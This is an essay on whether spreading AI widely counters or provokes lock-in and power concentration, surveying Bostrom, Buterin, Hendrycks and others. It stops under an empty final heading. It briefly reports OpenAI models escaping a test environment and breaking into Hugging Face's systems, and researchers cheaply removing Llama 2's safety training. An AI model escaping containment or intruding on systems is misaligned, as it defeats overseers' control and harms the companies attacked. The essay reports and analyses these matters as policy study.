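# Wide diffusion of AI as a counterweight to lock-in

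## What lock-in is and how the spread of AI might prevent it

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values prevail, is very likely to last for a very long time and nobody can change it in practice. Advanced artificial intelligence has raised concern about lock-in because it could let one group hold power, or fix its values in place, far longer than any past regime managed. A consolidator is a person, company, state or coalition that tries to bring all rival centres of power under its control. One proposed safeguard is diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to many actors. Its advocates argue that if enough people, firms and states have capable AI of their own, no consolidator can subdue them all. Critics answer that wide diffusion could itself lead to lock-in, because disorder and fear of attack push governments toward central control.

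Philosophers disagree about whether lock-in requires that change be impossible. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) tied lock-in to whether change is still possible. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) dropped that test because it is hard to say what counts as an option for beings built to dislike certain changes. It defines a feature as locked in at a given moment if the feature's long-run fate was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adds that some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course but never do. Rivals matter a good deal in those cases, because such a ruler may yield only to outside pressure.

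The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a moral code that nearly everybody accepts and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and he saw advantages in one, since it could end arms races. But he worried about a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it to correct it. When a single state goes wrong, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform.

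### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in becomes technically feasible once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, though they say little about how likely lock-in is. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of values, act on them faithfully, and keep anyone from interfering.

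A regime that wants its values to outlast its founders has to record them, but writing leaves gaps. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. An AGI that had studied a set of values in depth could answer such questions, and so could an emulation of a human brain, if anyone learns to make one. Digital storage then keeps the record intact. If a system stores many copies and uses the majority reading, the chance that random damage changes that reading falls exponentially with the number of copies. Machines can protect computation in the same way, by running each part of a job several times and passing on the most common result. A job of *w* operations then needs on the order of *w* log *w* operations, which is a manageable overhead even when *w* is enormous. Keeping copies on several continents protects against fires and earthquakes, so that only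 a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase the values.

Somebody also has to act on the institution's values, and human officials have always been the weak point because they have other desires. AGI systems could staff the whole institution instead, if their builders can solve the alignment problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for a dominant ruler than for a company in a competitive market, because human-level systems would be enough and a ruler who can ban competing systems can use slow and expensive checks. The systems might still drift, since one that keeps learning about the world may change its values. The institution could reset its systems often to a tested state, have copies with less exposure to the world supervise those with more, and start fresh copies of the original to vote on hard cases.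 A ruler afraid enough of drift could suppress philosophy or halt technological progress.

The last step is protection from interference. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build far more loyal AGI systems than there are people and assign one to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably equal or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Computation has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and if that continued, the same hour would cost between 3 cents and $1.70 ten years later. They expect the institution would need much less surveillance than this, only enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power, or from escaping into space. Their main doubt is about hacking, because a centralised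 world might be vulnerable to an attack that a decentralised one would survive.

"AGI and Lock-in" presents the case for preservation and protection as solid but expresses less confidence in faithful execution, because nobody can list every way an AI system's values might shift. Its most confident claim is that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, which a society could achieve by stagnating completely.

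For diffusion, the assumption of dominance matters more than any of these steps. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not argue that any group will achieve such dominance. Diffusion doesn't make it harder to store values or align AGI, and if anything it gives more people the ability to do both. It can help only by preventing such a majority from agreeing, which requires that enough powers refuse and can resist pressure to join.

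### Which causes of past collapse need a rival

Past regimes fell even when their rulers meant them to last. Finnveden and colleagues group the causes into four categories, some of which depend more than others on the existence of rivals.

Foreign intervention can end a regime only if rival states exist. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it. A regime with AGI would still face this danger if it had strong neighbours, but a world government would not.

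Every ruler dies, and the successor may think differently. AGI systems need not die, however, and MacAskill points out that a regime might also design the values of the next generation. The economist Bryan Caplan links even succession to rivalry between states. In a chapter on "the totalitarian threat", which he quoted on Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian states which coexist with free ones must expose their future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives Khrushchev's de-Stalinisation as an example of a successor loosening the system. On Caplan's account, news of better-off free societies drove such reforms, so without those societies a successor would have less reason to reform. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg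 that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, which suggests that old age does not remove most dictators. Caplan and Sandberg may both be right, since Caplan's argument is about what the next ruler believes rather than how long one ruler stays in power.

Technological and social change depends partly on rivals. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and agriculture favoured hierarchical societies over egalitarian ones. New values prevail in this way when the groups that hold them, which need not be foreign states, are close enough in strength to the old powers for a new advantage to change the outcome. An invention would be unlikely to displace a coalition with a vast lead and any number of loyal AI systems.

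A regime without foreign rivals can still face internal revolt. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, but a regime whose army consists of AI systems does not depend on such people. An uprising against a loyal security force can succeed only if the regime is not too much more powerful than its population. The spread of AI among citizens therefore affects whether a revolt can succeed, whatever happens between states.

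### Three channels of diffusion

AI spreads through open weights, cheap inference and hosted access. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. Hosted access means using a model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider or its government can cut off that access.

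| Channel | Use | Modify | Run without permission | Build a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, without owning chips | Only as far as the provider offers | No | Little; the user can train another model on the outputs while access lasts |
| Cheap inference | More use for the same money | No change | No change | Little; experiments cost less |
| Open weights | Yes, given enough chips | Yes, safeguards included | Yes | In part; the user can adapt the model but seldom has the means to retrain it from scratch |

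Open and closed models differ most sharply over permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do, which includes monitoring, limiting and revoking use, updating the safeguards, and discontinuing the model. The host loses all these powers over a copy that somebody has downloaded. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, so modifying a model without permission can also be cheap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close one that is already open.

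Permission is of little use without compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in an earlier review of open models that many actors lack the data to adapt them and the chips to use them at scale.

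Building a successor is harder still. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper but works only while someone else keeps making stronger models. An actor with downloaded weights can therefore keep using its current model indefinitely but still depend on others for the next generation.

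Cheap inference makes users more independent when they run models at home, but when it comes from a data centre, it draws them back to a host who can cut off the service. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, quotes a member who processed 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at home for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. That figure comes from one enthusiast and excludes the price of the machine. The study also found that central computing is often the better option for heavy workloads.

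### The counterweight claim as a chain

Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, and CSET lists a lower risk of concentrated control over the AI industry. Z.AI, which releases open models, has an interest in this point. In both documents, these benefits mainly mean competition between firms and a wider say in how AI develops. A counterweight to lock-in must do much more, because the recipients of AI must be able to resist someone trying to subdue them. That requires five things.

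1. Capabilities spread. The models that many actors can obtain must stay close to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The usual measure is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The public frontier counts only released systems, so a short lag behind it can go with a longer one behind what laboratories keep to themselves.
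2. The recipients are independent. An independent actor can keep using AI for its own ends against the wishes of a consolidator, and does not fail whenever others fail. The opposite condition is monoculture, in which many actors rely on the same few models and so share their errors, values and weak points.
3. They are strong enough to resist. This depends on their compute, and on the offence-defence balance: how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, at a given level of technology and spending.
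4. Nobody can withdraw their access, whether by closing accounts, holding back new releases or taking downloaded models out of use.
5. The spread does not itself provoke consolidation, for instance by arming criminals until frightened voters or governments accept central control.

A chain of five links can fail even if each link is likely to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Strengthening one link can also weaken another. Open weights do the most to secure access, but they do so by removing the host's control over misuse, which alarms governments. A more modest version of the claim requires diffusion only to lower the odds of lock-in or make consolidation harder, and it can survive a weak link. For example, ten states that rely on three models are less independent than they appear,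 but they still amount to more than one independent actor.

### National seizure and global lock-in

Lock-in of the whole world is a bigger event than a coup, a rigged election or a government order to shut down a service. 80,000 Hours asks separately whether totalitarian regimes will arise, whether one could dominate the world, and whether it could last forever. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within a thousand years and then survive for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and the estimate predates modern AI.

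Someone who seizes one country still faces all the outside pressures that Bostrom listed. So if open models helped citizens defeat a coup, that would be little evidence that rival powers could restrain a state with a commanding lead in AI. A balance between states also does not protect the people inside them. As the Forethought essay points out, a single country could use AGI to lock in its own order even without a global hegemon. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed so, existing borders and regimes might persist indefinitely. The world would then have several independent actors and no singleton, but many people could still live under rulers they could not remove.

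Power over one country can also grow into power over the world. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who have secured ten years in power use them to secure twenty more, and then another forty. A country that entrenched its own regime early could later lock in the world order if it outgrew its rivals. MacAskill thinks this could happen fast in an intelligence explosion, when AI capability grows faster than exponentially, because even a small lead could soon become decisive. A lag of a few months that would be harmless at an ordinary pace of progress might then leave rivals unable to catch up.

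## The case that spreading AI widely prevents entrenchment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favors diffusion out of the same fear that a small lead can become decisive. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, he argues that economies of scale widen leads over time, because an actor with twice its rival's resources can make more than twice the progress. In the past, diseconomies of scale such as infighting, slow communication and distance held large actors back. Diffusion also limited them, as workers took what they knew to new employers, poorer countries caught up by trading with richer ones, and competitors took products apart and copied them.

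Buterin thinks these restraints have weakened. Automation lets a few people run a worldwide operation, so growing large is easier than it was. Ideas still spread, but control of technology spreads less than it did because companies now sell products that people can use but cannot alter. Hosted AI is a clear example, since millions of customers can rent a model without adding to the number of independent actors. Buterin therefore doubts that ordinary sales will keep power dispersed and wants governments to mandate diffusion.

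Some of the rules Buterin has in mind already exist. The European Union requires phones to charge through a common port, which makes it harder to build a closed range of products, and China has made foreign companies share technology in return for access to its market. Buterin also suggests a tax on proprietary products, modelled on the EU's carbon charge on imports. The rate would fall to zero for a company that shares its technology, for instance by making it open source, so an AI developer that kept its weights secret would pay the tax. He also favours interoperability, even without a company's consent. For example, an outsider might build an alternative app for a social network, so that users could drop the official software and still reach their friends.

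Only a government can impose such rules, and governments are among those that might consolidate power. Buterin's earlier essay *d/acc* (2025) observes that any AI safety regulation would by default exempt the government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. The same exemption would badly weaken a diffusion mandate, since a state could make its companies share while keeping its own best systems secret.

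### Defence that needs no central authority

Diffusion also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. Buterin's answer is a programme he calls d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Its supporters try to speed up technologies that protect people, preferring those that do not give more power to a central authority. The programme covers defence against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation.

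Buterin argues that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest, or by a "protector" who offers safety and then stays in power permanently. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay little attention to defence. He writes that they may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear while leaving in place the conditions that would produce another one.

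He illustrates the programme with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already caught two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it within about a day, and open instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together with air filtering, this ends the outbreak in two months without any authority having to order a lockdown. The scenario describes what defensive technology would need to achieve, but it is not evidence that the technology can achieve it.

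One objection Buterin found especially compelling is that there may be too little time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, society can't wait for better vaccines and safer software. He would begin with legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and misuses. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one without military ties, signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour a friend or shut down a single rival.

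This is a central switch, which is in tension with the rest of the programme. But its all-or-nothing design limits how someone trying to consolidate power could use it, because a pause that stops everyone leaves the ranking of powers roughly unchanged, unless someone has a large hidden stock of chips. Buterin describes both measures as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

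### Rulers who no longer need people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a country's rulers treat its people well largely because they need them. A modern state depends on its population for its wealth and its army, which gives citizens bargaining power, and companies have to pay well for talent. If AI can do the work, rulers and owners can draw their power from land, capital and control of AI instead. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose work they don't need to tax. In their summary of the series, they warn that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen".

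Drago and Laine's historical example is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine conclude that cheap and widely available tools can change who holds power even if nobody's morals improve.

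The example comes from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, which also raises a problem for the counterweight claim. Competing states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive. If a new technology makes a harsh society stronger than a free one, competition pushes every state toward harshness. A world of many rival states could therefore be safe from a global singleton while rivalry made each state worse to live in. On this argument, AI has to reach ordinary people as well as their governments. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, examines a similar danger as a tail risk, in which AGI concentrates the global economy so heavily that democratic and egalitarian institutions break.

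Drago and Laine's remedy is to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratise institutions. Diffusion should keep people productive for as long as possible, through tools that make human workers more effective rather than replace them. It should also spread ownership, with small businesses able to fine-tune models on their own local knowledge and households eventually owning the chips that run the models. A company that wants to replace an employee can easily afford an AI worker at $20,000 a year, but most individuals can't. Open-weight models push such prices down. In the longer run, each person would have AI agents that are aligned to them individually and earn income for them.

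They put averting catastrophe first because they expect a large AI-enabled attack to make central control politically possible, and they think locking down the labs is the most likely way to bring on the curse. They want governments to fund defensive technology, as the American programme Operation Warp Speed did for Covid vaccines, rather than restrict AI. But they don't favour spreading AI to everyone, and they accept that limiting totalitarian states' AI capabilities reduces the concentration of power.

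Drago and Laine also admit that keeping people useful is not a permanent fix. In 2025 they hoped it would work for at least a few more years, partly because AI was still poor at long tasks. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it may not work for as long as they hoped. Their plan depends on people using that time to acquire a share of the AI economy before employers stop needing their labour.

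### Resilience instead of restriction

Some people favour diffusion without expecting anything as drastic as the intelligence curse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did. They consider a takeover by misaligned AI speculative and worry more about people and companies using AI for their own ends, with results that include concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They write that preventing such concentration often means making powerful AI more widely available.

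Critics of nonproliferation use the term for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open weights. They argue that such policies can't last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. They also argue that nonproliferation would create single points of failure by encouraging a monoculture, like the one that let worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s, and that a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if a model's weights leaked.

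Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to keep functioning after a shock. They would place most defences where an attack does its damage. A model can receive the same request for a persuasive email from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can scan for suspicious patterns and a browser can block a malicious site. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't require control over who has AI.

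*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) connects this argument to the growth of state power. Nuclear nonproliferation could work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent and that restrictions can delay wide access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers, and it would face the same demand for controls with each new technology. The paper predicts that this would permanently expand the government's powers over what people may build and publish.

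The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed, because emergency powers over a technology can last but don't always. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, before courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. But terrorism with dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that the country accepted.

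The two acknowledge that their approach has drawbacks. They expect a rough transition for poorly defended institutions such as schools, hospitals and power grids, and they doubt that the American government is good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They also concede that open models and greater competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend both "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

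Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes superintelligence more seriously but still resists central control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, a world regulated for stability. Toner thinks parts of the AI safety community lean toward stasis. Her examples include Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", with its case for worldwide surveillance, and the long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects are better, perhaps ideally one. Most of the plans for success she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and they leave what happens next for later.

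Toner accepts that misuse or misaligned AI could end dynamism. "But if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded," she writes. By that standard, a safety policy fails if it prevents a catastrophe by putting one group in charge, because it replaces one permanent loss with another. She values open models for the decentralised use, testing and research they allow, but would add some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases frontier models openly. She says she doesn't have a solution.

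### The industry letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to American policymakers in support of open models, on 24 July 2026. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. The letter appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American systems, and while officials in Washington were talking of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

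The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and in cloud services, chips and applications, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They add that customers who run their own models keep control of their data and can't become dependent on a single provider. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admit that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

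An incident that month supports the last point. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and signed the letter. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), closed commercial models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself. This shows that a victim can need AI that no provider can withhold, although one case is weak evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

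The signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and many of the others sell hosting, software or computers to the same customers. Axios contrasts them with companies that sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic, which did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that open release is irreversible, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open models. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for why Google and OpenAI signed, since their models are mostly closed, but signing didn't oblige them to release anything.

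The letter is about markets, security and American leadership, and it makes no claim about permanent lock-in. Its stated goal is in some tension with a global balance of power, because the signatories want the United States to lead. If they fully succeeded, thousands of companies might compete while one government was far ahead of all others.

Some supporters of openness think that publishing model weights will not be enough to disperse power. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that researchers can now work at the frontier only by joining one of a few private laboratories, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, with its own large-scale compute. He expects it to have a smaller budget than the largest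 laboratories, but hopes that this constraint will lead its researchers to ideas the laboratories overlook.

### What the case assumes

These authors disagree about how dangerous AI is, but their arguments all depend on leads growing slowly enough for others to catch up. Drago and Laine make this explicit. They expect several powers of comparable strength because they doubt that the first developer whose AI can improve itself will gain an enormous lead.

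Defenders, using tools that anyone may have, also have to keep pace with attackers. Buterin treats this as a condition of his whole programme. Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for it comes from software, where defenders used freely available bug-finding tools on their own systems and had better access to those systems than attackers did. Defenders have no such advantage in biology, so proposals there depend heavily on controlling materials and equipment.

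Recipients of AI need chips as well as weights, and Konwinski's commons and the letter's request for more compute for start-ups and researchers both reflect this need. Much of the programme also depends on capable governments that will act before an emergency and accept limits on their own advantage, which a government that wanted to entrench itself would have strong reason to refuse.

Finally, people who have AI have to be able to use it to resist. A good model on a home computer can help its owner earn a living, expose corruption or secure a network, but it is much less clear how it would help against an army of loyal machines. Drago and Laine hope to prevent that conflict by keeping rulers dependent on people for as long as possible.

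## The case that spreading AI leads to central control

The case for diffusion assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. If they can't, spreading AI may create demand for the central control that advocates of diffusion hope to prevent. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a version of this argument about technology in general and mentions AI mostly in passing.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. A ball can't go back in the urn once it is drawn, because people can't un-invent a technology.

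Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but in this world anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because scientists would have to explain the danger to persuade colleagues not to publish, and others would soon make the same discovery. After losing a few cities, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

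The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

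- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

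Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development is hardly realistic, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe if it succeeded. Slowing the most dangerous research can buy time, but it doesn't help if nobody ever develops a defence.

Changing people's motives would also do little, because nobody knows how few attackers a black ball would require. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, and suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers required could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, that reduction would make a difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

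That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output. It would also need global governance, because a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, could become a haven for attackers.

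This is a serious problem for the counterweight claim, which relies on some powers being able to refuse to join a dominant coalition. If one attacker could kill billions, other states could not safely let any power refuse. Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it gives only one reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and he doesn't weigh that reason against the others. He repeats his worry about a bad singleton, and warns that a surveillance system kept on standby could become "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also argues that building such a system carefully in calm times might lower the risk of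 totalitarianism if it prevents a worse one from being built in a crisis. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warned against relying too much on governance.

### Control after a catastrophe, or for fear of one

Bostrom's argument explains why people might want central control, but somebody still has to impose it. A catastrophe might make people accept it. In the "easy nukes" world, Bostrom expects strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, if that would prevent another attack. With AI, a small group might use an open-weight model to make a pathogen, and the survivors might then demand surveillance of everyone who runs a capable model. Drago and Laine fear a similar reaction, which is why their plan starts with averting catastrophes.

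This route depends on how people respond to disorder, which political scientists have studied, and on whether emergency powers last. For the lock-in to be global, countries would also have to merge their controls, or one would have to impose its own on the rest.

Governments might also centralise control before any disaster happens. Bostrom describes frightened states rushing to build universal surveillance, or jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He sees some reason to act early, since a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

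A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, applies this reasoning to open models. The only proposal it finds for dealing with extreme misuse of downloaded models is something like Bostrom's panopticon. It quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects that an "army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists who used an open model to build a bioweapon. The post replies that AI is already starting to help with bioweapons, that the superintelligent defenders don't exist, and that no country could impose worldwide surveillance alone. It still opposes regulating open models today, because they are one of the few checks on the power of the leading laboratories.

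### Striking before rivals catch up

A leader that sees its advantage shrinking may attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An AI leader could reason the same way if open weights and distillation were about to end its lead. But neither attack happened, and both the Soviet Union and China became nuclear powers.

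Hendrycks and his co-authors, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, worry more about attacks on the leading state. They expect states that are falling behind to sabotage a leader that tries to gain a monopoly on power. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then escalate by having insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it might openly attack the cooling or power systems of the rival's data centres, and eventually bomb them. Large data centres are hard to protect, so any state that tries for dominance must expect somebody to disable its project.

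Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept that fear of a rival's AI can lead to attacks, but they think the threat of attack could prevent a monopoly. They reject a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence and call their own plan the "Multipolar Strategy". But this standoff might be unstable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues see a related danger and want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Diffusion could also weaken deterrence if developers could train dangerous systems at many small sites, since saboteurs would have trouble finding every site.

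The plan treats terrorists and small pariah states differently from great powers. Threats can deter a great power because it has much to lose, but a terrorist group may not care about them, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what it is able to do. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, where a pathogen copies itself faster than anyone can develop a cure, and in critical infrastructure such as power grids, where operators may leave software unpatched for years. Their general rule is to widely spread technologies that favour defence and restrict those that favour catastrophic attack.

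They would ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist. They worry more about a developer publishing such a model than about a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use it for a bioweapon. They would also track AI chips as governments track enriched uranium. A chip could report its location and stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Whoever granted that permission would have the power to turn chips off. Under d/acc, Buterin would accept a pause only if it stopped every chip at once, whereas a separate licence for each chip would let whoever controlled the licences shut down a single opponent.

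Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a few people to own everything. They suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's compute, which only that citizen could activate or lease out. They also say nonproliferation can't last forever and is meant to give society time to build better defences.

### Whether concentration would reduce other dangers

If it is dangerous for many actors to have AI, it might be safer for only one to have it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* sets out three versions of this argument. A developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. If only one actor had dangerous capabilities, nobody else could misuse them.

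80,000 Hours gives three replies. Regulation, international agreements and technical progress could reduce these dangers without a dictatorship. The struggle to become the single power could make competition more desperate, so the benefits might come only after a period of greater danger. And some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit that detects hidden goals in an AI system makes a takeover harder for people as well as for AI. 80,000 Hours isn't sure whether concentration would make the other risks of AI better or worse.

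The paper also warns that campaigns against concentration of power could backfire. If everyone believes that everyone else is trying to seize power, some may try to seize it first. A leader's preventive strike has the same motive, and open models alone would not remove it, because a rival's secret systems could still be far ahead.

### Whether diffusion or the capability is to blame

Of these routes, diffusion matters most in the "easy nukes" case, where the danger comes from the number of people who can use the weapon. A bomb that only one government can build may be terrible, but controlling it doesn't require police to monitor everyone's home. So an open-weight model that let anyone start a pandemic would be a cause of any crackdown that followed.

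But in Bostrom's story the secret gets out whatever the scientists do. If the same is true of AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, closing a model only delays the danger. The delay is valuable if people use it to build defences. If no adequate defence is possible, the delay merely postpones the pressure for central control.

Preventive strikes can happen without wide diffusion. Bostrom's "safe first strike" case involves two superpowers that could each destroy the other by attacking first. Closed laboratories in two countries could produce the same fear without releasing any models. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that one state with a monopoly on superintelligence could build an "unshakable totalitarian regime", so a dangerous capability can lead to lock-in even if it never spreads.

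The argument therefore shows only that spreading certain capabilities before there is a defence against them could lead to lock-in. That risk has to be compared with the risks of restriction. For example, if open release raised the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and one catastrophe in ten led to permanent central control, release would add one percentage point to the risk of lock-in. On this measure, restriction would be better only if it added less than that by concentrating power. Neither Bostrom nor Hendrycks and colleagues estimate these numbers.

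### How restriction can concentrate power

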